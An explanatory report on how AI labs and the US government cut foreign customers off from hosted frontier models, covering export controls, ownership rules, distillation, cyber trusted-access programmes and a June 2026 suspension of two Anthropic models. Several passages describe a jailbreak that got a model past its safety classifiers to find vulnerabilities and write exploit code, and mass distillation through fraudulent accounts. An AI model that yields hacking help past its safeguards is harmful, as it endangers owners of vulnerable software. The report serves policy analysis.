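# How frontier AI labs should decide which foreign customers lose access to their strongest models

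## What does it mean to cut a customer off from an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, known as AI labs, can build one; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. They sell access to their models to banks, software firms, hospitals, ministries and individuals in much of the world. Customers usually send text or files to the model over the internet and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model itself.

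Cutting a customer off from an AI model means withdrawing access that the customer already had. A lab can do this because it provides the model as a service, whereas the seller of a printing press can't stop the buyer from using it. Suppose a bank in Lisbon has used a lab's strongest model for some months to check its software. Then an official in Washington sends a letter asking for the bank's use to stop, or the lab's own security staff want it stopped because they have noticed something odd in the bank's requests. The lab can shut the bank out within hours, and it has to decide whether it should, how much of the service to take away, and on what grounds.

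### Hosted access and weights

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Some labs publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Once a customer has downloaded one, the lab can stop releasing new versions or change the terms for later users, but the customer's copy will still work.

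The other arrangement is hosted access, in which the customer uses the model over the internet while it stays on servers that belong to the lab or a cloud company. The host has to accept each request, run it and send back the result. It can therefore end the service by refusing new requests, with nothing to retrieve from the customer. This is why only hosted access can be cut off in any useful sense. The customer still keeps all the code and analysis the model has already produced for it, so closing the account does not undo past help.

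### The path of one request

The Lisbon bank may never deal with the lab directly. For example, its programmers might use a code-review tool from a Portuguese software firm. The tool would send each request to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from many makers. Bedrock would run the request on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and send the answer back through the tool.

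Rozenshtein writes that the weights of a model served over the internet never leave Anthropic's servers, which is right for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. Bedrock works differently. As AWS's *Data protection* explains, the maker delivers its model to AWS, which copies the maker's software into accounts that AWS owns and runs, one for each maker in each region (a cluster of data centres in one part of the world). The maker cannot get into those accounts or see customers' requests there. The bank's question may never reach Anthropic's machines. AWS also sells access to the same model through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and login (AWS, 2026). Two AWS customers using the same model can therefore depend on different companies to keep them connected.

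Someone can deny the bank access at each stage of this path. The software firm can drop it as a client. AWS can decline to open the model to the software firm's account. When Fable 5 came out, AWS enabled it for accounts gradually, partly based on how much they already used Bedrock. Account holders also had to agree to let AWS keep their traffic and share it with Anthropic, which wanted thirty days of requests and answers and the right to have people review them. A firm whose own clients forbid such sharing could not use the model, whatever its nationality.

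Customers can also be refused at the cloud marketplace, where they accept the seller's offer. Fable 5 has its own marketplace product number, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. In an older thread on AWS's user forum, *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, a customer who wanted Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, got a message that the offer was "not available to accept in this country". The customer had picked a region in Virginia and could get models from Amazon and Meta. The accepted reply suggested that the account might be a Chinese one. If so, the refusal depended on the account's country, not on where the computing would happen.

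Limiting a model by region is a cruder way to control access. At launch, Bedrock offered Fable 5 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Our bank could easily use Stockholm, since the host can learn where a request runs from its region, but very little about who sent it. Regional limits matter most to customers who must keep their data in a particular country, because they can't use a model that isn't offered in their local region.

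Access also depends on the tier of the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Any customer can buy Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen requests for dangerous content. Mythos 5 comes without those limits and is available only to a small group of vetted customers, an arrangement known as a trusted-access programme. The successor models of September 2026 kept the division. Anthropic also placed the newer public version in a category it calls Covered Models, whose conditions on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever anyone offers the model (AWS, 2026), including in other companies' data centres.

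The narrowest gates restrict single capabilities. When a classifier judges a request about hacking or biology to be harmful, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5, at the weaker model's price. A lab can tighten such a gate without excluding any customer. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, it had a new classifier to block one particular way around its safeguards. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers at the bank, like all others who used the model, would have got back slightly less of it than they had before the suspension. Whether so small a loss counts as a cut-off is partly a matter of taste, but for a firm whose whole business is finding security holes, the restriction comes close to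 one.

### Who can end access

A lab, a government or a cloud company can cut a customer off from a model. The lab writes the terms of service, including any rules about which countries and owners it will serve. A government can act through the law. The cloud company between the lab and the customer chooses which regions offer a model and when to retire it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, partners set the retirement dates on their own platforms, and these may differ from Anthropic's.

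More often the cloud company carries out someone else's decision. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government wrote to Anthropic, and AWS then announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. A bank at the end of such a chain may have no contract with the government, the lab or the cloud company.

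Governments act mainly through two bodies of law, and people often confuse them.

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places, persons or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the main system under the Export Administration Regulations. A licence is the bureau's permission for a specified transaction. The regulations cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of American origin anywhere, with exceptions such as published information. But BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says that an item covered by the regulations needs a licence only where another rule requires one.

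One such rule, on "deemed exports", applies when a company in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner there, and counts this as exporting it to the foreigner's own country. If an engineer from India on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to India and needs whatever licence a shipment there would need. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that permanent residents and people with the legal status of "protected individuals" do not count as foreign for this purpose.

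The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides who goes on it. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry, but dealings that don't involve those items stay lawful. A listed party can ask BIS in writing to remove it.

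An "is informed" letter is a private letter from BIS telling a company that it now needs a licence for a specified kind of transaction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists it alongside three milder notices, which warn an exporter about a suspicious party or ask it to look harder at an order. The milder notices are strong suggestions, although BIS will hold it against a company that ignored one and later broke the rules. Only the "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement by itself. BIS gets this power from clauses in the regulations, one of which, on military intelligence, lets it inform a company "individually by specific notice".

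Is-informed letters are attractive because they are fast. BIS can write to one company about an item that no list mentions, without public consultation, and make the general rule later. *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) recounts that BIS did this with chip companies in 2022, weeks before it published broad limits on chip exports to China. The lawyer in that report complained of unequal treatment, which is hard to avoid when some firms receive a letter and their rivals do not.

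Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named persons, companies or countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, and OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes several kinds, from lists of individuals to near-total bans on trade with Cuba or North Korea. The main list names Specially Designated Nationals, whose property Americans must freeze. An American company may not sell anyone on that list any product, whether a chatbot subscription or a tractor, unless an exemption or an OFAC licence allows it. Export controls instead restrict particular items, so a lab can often comply by withholding one model while still selling the others.

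### Four grounds

The grounds for cutting off a customer are location, ownership or nationality, intended use, and conduct. Exporters have used a similar division for decades. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts for exporters to establish about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last four resemble the grounds for exclusion.

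The simplest ground for cutting off a customer is location. A lab or a law excludes everyone in a given country, which seems to be why the forum user's request failed. This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes many people who have done nothing wrong.

A cutoff can depend on a customer's ownership or nationality, wherever the customer is. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not itself listed. A company in Lisbon or Singapore would be blocked if two blocked shareholders owned 30 and 20 percent of it. The June order applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so it covered a French researcher in California but not an American in Paris.

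Some restrictions depend on the customer's intended use. BIS's military-intelligence rule, as it stood in 2024, required a licence for any item under the regulations if the exporter knew that it would serve the military intelligence of China, Russia or certain other countries, and officials were to presume that the licence should be refused. Such a rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the seller has to know what the buyer means to do and the model can be used for almost anything.

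Conduct is what the customer has done. For hosted models, the host can monitor it. AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to thirty days to detect abuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, but for most of OpenAI's models it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Anthropic wants the full record because some misuse shows up only across many exchanges.

A lab can learn a customer's country, and with more difficulty its owners, before the first request. It can detect misuse only after the customer has started using the model, so misuse nearly always leads the lab to withdraw access rather than refuse it at the start. Misuse is also the only ground for cutting off a customer that the customer can avoid by behaving well. An honest Chinese-owned software company can do nothing about its parent company, and OFAC's criteria allow it to add a person to a sanctions list for a close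 family tie to someone already on it.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Cutting off an existing customer can be very different from turning away a new one, even under the same rule. A new customer can buy another model, perhaps a slightly worse one, but an existing customer has already built on the service. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies affected by the June shutdown, lists what a company may have to review before it moves its work to another model. The list includes its own policies, promises to clients, limits on where data may go, validation procedures and industry rules. A bank, for example, may have to review all of these.

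Some software runs on the customer's own machines but needs a key from the vendor, and US export rules control the key as strictly as the software. If the government adds the customer to the Entity List after the sale, every later key needs whatever export licence the listing requires, even if the first key needed none. The customer can keep using the software until its current key expires. A customer cut off from a hosted model loses access immediately, because the model can't be used without the host.

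A lab has gentler options when it decides for itself to cut customers off. It can stop selling the model to new customers while still serving existing ones, set a cutoff date some months away, or remove a single capability. An order that takes effect immediately rules out these options, and it can affect customers who didn't know they relied on the model. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for tools that adopt the newest model automatically, and for vendors that might keep sending requests to a suspended one. The bank in Lisbon might learn that it had been using Fable 5 only when its code-review tool stopped working.

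## Which foreign customers do AI labs exclude by their own rules?

The bank in Lisbon passes OpenAI's first test because Portugal is on the company's list of places where customers may use its models. OpenAI wrote that list and can remove Portugal without any instruction from the US government. Anthropic has its own list and also considers who owns the customer. Both companies restrict how customers may use their models to train rivals, and both keep their models' strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted.

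### Countries

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists well over a hundred places without giving reasons. Customers who use the service elsewhere, or offer it to people there, risk losing their accounts. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded places, but mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela are missing from the supported list. Taiwan is included, and so is Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the areas under Russian occupation.

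OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan, so OpenAI can't be choosing countries by how well they are governed. American sanctions would explain why Cuba and North Korea are missing, but not why mainland China and Hong Kong are, and outsiders can only guess at the reason for those two. Anthropic explains slightly more. Its *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) sends customers to a similar list, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the limits to legal, regulatory and security risks, but doesn't say which risk applies to which country.

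Rules about location also affect people who only visit an unsupported country. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, someone who connects from one may keep getting the error message after going home. An engineer at the Lisbon bank who checks her work from a hotel in Shanghai may have to clear her browser's cookies before she can use the service again. Paying from an unsupported country is worse, because OpenAI blocks the customer.

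### Owners

If a lab excludes customers only by country, a company in Shenzhen that can't open an account at home can open one through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic stopped this on 4 September 2025 by barring any organisation whose owners control it from a place where Claude isn't available, wherever the organisation itself operates. That includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

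Anthropic's rule covers control as well as majority ownership. It excludes a games studio in Lisbon if a Shenzhen group owns 60% of it. If the group owns 45% but appoints most of the directors, the studio is below the 50% line, but the broader wording about control probably still excludes it. A studio wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living in Lisbon seems to be allowed, since no company in China owns or controls it. Finding out which of these cases a customer fits is harder than writing the rule. OFAC's test for sanctioned owners starts at exactly 50%, so a fifty-fifty joint venture would meet it but not Anthropic's, which requires more than 50%.

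TRT World quoted a commentator who called Anthropic's ban on companies with Chinese owners the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. If so, neither OpenAI nor Google had one at the time. The Decoder reported that the ban also covers companies with Russian, Iranian or North Korean owners. Anthropic's announcement names only China, but it ties the rule to its list of unsupported regions. If Anthropic added another country to that list, customers in that country would lose Claude, and so would the foreign subsidiaries of its companies.

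Anthropic's main reason for its rule is that the law may force a company under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Anthropic argues that such a company would struggle to refuse, whatever its staff wanted, so the rule doesn't imply that the company has done anything wrong. Anthropic also fears that subsidiaries will build products that end up serving foreign militaries, use Claude to improve their own AI models, and compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

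The strength of the compulsion argument depends on the customer. A government that pressures a subsidiary can get the subsidiary's account, the answers it has received and whatever it has built with them, but not the model's weights. That could give the government a great deal if the subsidiary writes drone software, but it gives very little if the subsidiary runs a hotel chain's booking chatbot. Anthropic excludes both subsidiaries from its weakest models as well as its strongest. Competition is a reason to refuse a rival AI developer, as most companies would anyway, but it hardly applies to the hotel chain.

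A blunt rule spares Anthropic from judging thousands of subsidiaries one by one, on evidence about their parents that it mostly can't get. Case-by-case judgment would also let a determined parent put its military work in whichever subsidiary looked most innocent. But the blunt rule denies access to a large number of ordinary businesses.

### Distillation

A lab can also exclude customers for what they do with the model. The conduct that worries American labs most is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distils those models.

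Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three.

The accounts averaged just under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. In Anthropic's example, one request telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model,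 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, infrastructure indicators and request metadata. It says the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. These claims are specific, but Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the records. It also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the model and argues in the same post for limits on chip exports to China.

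None of the three labs could have bought Claude within the rules, because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. They had broken the rules on location and ownership before they distilled anything. They got access through resellers, whose networks of accounts mix the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. So the ban on distillation mostly matters for these resellers, who may be in any country, and for the customers who bought access from them, perhaps without knowing where it came from. Anthropic also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, the kinds of account resellers had used most often.

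On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

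They are right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic agrees. Reuters notes that it isn't illegal in itself, and the labs' case rests largely on their terms of service, which restrict using a model's outputs to build a competitor. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed some of the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

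In *Cut Off*, a spring 2026 commentary, Leicht argues that labs can't tolerate distillation for long, because a lab has to earn back its research costs before someone copies the result, perhaps within six months. Leicht expects the labs to respond with heavier identity checks and more conditions based on geopolitics. But he also reports that many people at the labs think better monitoring and usage rules would solve the problem. If they're right, distillation is a poor argument for excluding whole countries, since a lab could catch the few customers who do it and leave everyone else alone.

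### Admission

AI labs let customers use ordinary models unless a rule excludes them, but they require customers to get approval before using models that are unusually good at hacking.

In early April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which had no open sign-up and gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix holes in important software before attackers did. According to a guide by the vendor WaveSpeedAI, the partners Anthropic named were mostly large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip firms Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The list also included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Leicht describes allied governments reading the list and finding only American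 names. Anthropic kept the names of some 40 other members private, so some may have been foreign, but no ally could name one.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that a successful attack on any of these members' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test favours big suppliers with customers in many countries. Portugal has about ten million people, so hardly any purely Portuguese organisation could reach the figure, even if an attack would badly harm its patients or passengers.

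Anthropic again declined to name the members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeated a list of countries that the Financial Times had obtained from an unnamed source. The list included Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe, but none in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia or the Middle East. Anthropic said it intended to extend access much further in future. Ten days later the US order arrived, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access while Cisco and some other early testers kept theirs, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

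OpenAI took a more open approach with its own scheme, which it had started in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with looser limits on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI showed the model to American agencies and to the other governments in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), and that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. DigitalToday reported that in late May OpenAI added South Korea and Japan to a separate programme for governments, which had previously covered the United States and Canada.

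Both labs now take applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. The Lisbon bank's security team could apply for the lowest, Defense Access, and expect an answer in about two days if it could prove its identity and describe its work. If the bank also wanted to test its systems by attacking them, it would need Red Team Access, which requires more evidence, such as a security certificate, the name of the testing team's leader and a redacted report from an earlier test. The highest tier is for teams that test systems like power grids or the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government and sets no target for finishing, so a European payment network operator that wants the fullest version of the model is in effect also applying to the US government.

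In October 2026 the same page listed five factors that could keep an organisation out: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic could verify it, its legal environment, whom the work was for, and the tier it requested. The legal environment covered the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. The 2025 ownership rule rests on the same concern, but this factor had no ownership threshold, so a company in a supported country with no foreign parent could fail on it. Anthropic also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It made no exception for allied countries, so this would have applied to a contractor to the Portuguese navy. The version of the page current in December omits these factors. A refused applicant may try again after seven days with stronger evidence,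 but it may now have to guess why it was refused.

In OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, the lower tier (Daybreak Blue) loosens the limits on some general models. Daybreak Red opens the specialised hacking models to approved organisations, though GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of them, needs further approval. OpenAI says it weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It doesn't mention nationality or ownership. An outside firm, Persona, may check that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then checks "eligibility and suitability" internally, but *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* doesn't describe these checks any further. Nationality could be considered at that stage, and a refused foreign applicant couldn't tell.

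Customers who don't get direct access to Mythos 5 can still get some of its benefits. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with the model, and Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to put it inside other firms' security products. Users get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions, so they would find it much harder to make the model write an attack. For a foreign hospital that only wants to fix its software, this may be nearly as good as direct access. It doesn't help companies that Anthropic's country or ownership rules exclude from its services.

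| Ground | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Country list. Cites legal, regulatory and security risks. | Country list. Gives no reasons. |
| Ownership | Excludes companies under the control of an unsupported region, including any more than 50% owned by companies there. Explains why at length. | No ownership test on its country page. |
| Use | Bans some uses in every cyber tier. In October 2026 it also explained its caution about military, intelligence and police customers. | Cyber tiers cover authorised security work only, with no resale or use for outside customers. |
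| Conduct | Restricts training rivals on its outputs. Has published accusations, counts and detection methods. | Restricts training rivals on its outputs. |
| Admission | Three cyber tiers, the highest reviewed with the US government. Its reasons for refusal were public in October and gone from the page by December. | Two cyber tiers, plus a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Lists general factors. |

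Neither lab lists computing capacity as a reason to refuse customers, but it may decide some cases. Every request to a hosted model uses chips that could be serving someone else, and Leicht argues that when chips are short, a lab has less reason to pay to enter another country. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, seemed to confirm that capacity matters when he said in Seoul that OpenAI had the computing power to offer wider access than Glasswing. If a lab turns a foreign applicant away partly because its servers are full, a better application won't help, and the applicant should know that before paying for a new security certificate.

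## What happened when the US government barred foreigners from two models in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company released them. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. Foreign customers can therefore lose a model suddenly even if they follow all of a lab's rules, because the lab's own government can order it to cut them off.

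### Before the launch

American officials already had doubts about whom Anthropic was giving access to its models. Drawing partly on the Washington Post's reporting, Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos through Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A person close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut the company off once the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls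 before Fable 5 came out.

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary scheme for labs to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The order deliberately avoided licences. Several people told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that its new release would be the scheme's first test. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, one part of the government approved a model that another part shut down the same week.

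### The letter

The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards), and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that day, and added that other labs' models worried him too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Politico heard a different account, in which the government had first asked Amazon what it thought of the model.

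The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true, since Amodei argued on the phone that the flaw was narrow, and officials who wanted the model gone by evening may have taken that as a refusal.

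Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Eastern time. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that stays on the lab's own servers.

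By 10pm Anthropic had taken both models offline. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

### Why Americans lost the models too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic may know where a customer is connecting from, but that doesn't establish the customer's nationality. Business accounts are even harder to check, since one account may serve thousands of employees whose nationality only the employer knows. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

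This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could not have checked everyone's nationality in an evening, and letting a foreigner through could have brought criminal penalties. The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, because only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Glasswing and Anthropic had vetted each of them. It might have asked the American ones to keep their foreign employees off the model and restored access within days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the government later had to write an exception for the foreign employees of American companies, so excluding them was a real obstacle.

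### The disputed finding

Anthropic first responded on the evening of the order, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least capable models. Anthropic concluded that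 the jailbreak had only got Fable 5 to answer probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

A senior official gave Fox Business a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. The official offered no evidence, whereas Anthropic at least named the models it had used for comparison. More than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic's test shows that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was commonplace, but it can't show how far a more determined attacker would have got by the same route. Officials had reason to care about that, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

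The jailbreak also doesn't explain the whole order. Vetted organisations received Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards, so a way to bypass those safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Lutnick's fear of foreign military intelligence better explains the restriction on Mythos 5, especially after the dispute over the Korean company. An administration official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's own security apparatus had hardened its defences. Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan repeats the report but adds that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

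A foreign customer could address very few of these concerns. The Lisbon bank, for example, can prove that it has no Russian shareholders, but it can't fix Fable 5's classifiers or strengthen the Pentagon's networks.

### Who lost access, and for how long

Developers who had left Fable 5 running long jobs found them frozen partway through. Companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Subscribers to several paid plans, which included Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, got less than four days of that fourteen-day trial.

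Early testers that kept their access, such as Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, were using Mythos Preview, the April version, as Constantin reported. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The NSA had pushed for export controls, which then cut off part of its own access.

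On 12 June ENISA lost an offer of access to Mythos. It had no working access, so the order did not cut it off in the way that Constantin described. Anthropic had offered the agency a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, which would have made it the first EU body to get the model. In early June an ENISA official confirmed that it did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described the two sides as still negotiating terms.

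By 10 September, 90 days after the order, the European Commission had confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency did not get the newer version, 5.1. The licence requirement was in force for only the first 18 of those days. Security negotiations that had begun before the order probably account for some of the remaining delay. Anthropic was also still consulting the US government about its foreign partners after the requirement ended, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay this caused.

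| Group | Model | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own platforms | Fable 5 | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| Fable 5 users on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Fable 5 | Slightly more than 19 days |
| More than 100 approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | 14 days until clearance on 26 June, with access back by 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | Legally barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18 |
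| Foreign members of Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days; many were still waiting on 30 June |
| Cisco, Dragos and some other early testers | Mythos Preview | None |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Access had not begun; 90 days from the order to confirmation |

The row for foreign members of Glasswing is the least certain. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to bring back more partners, American and foreign. A one-line update the next day described access to both models as "now restored" but did not specify which partners that included.

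### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no lab knows how to build. Amodei then took a less prominent role. His co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, which eased the friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

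Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

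Fable 5 stayed under the ban even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, because anyone with a credit card could use it, whereas the government could name and check a hundred organisations for access to Mythos 5. But the list of approved organisations treated foreigners unequally, since access depended more on their employer's nationality than on their own. A French analyst at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but an equally qualified one at a bank in Paris could not.

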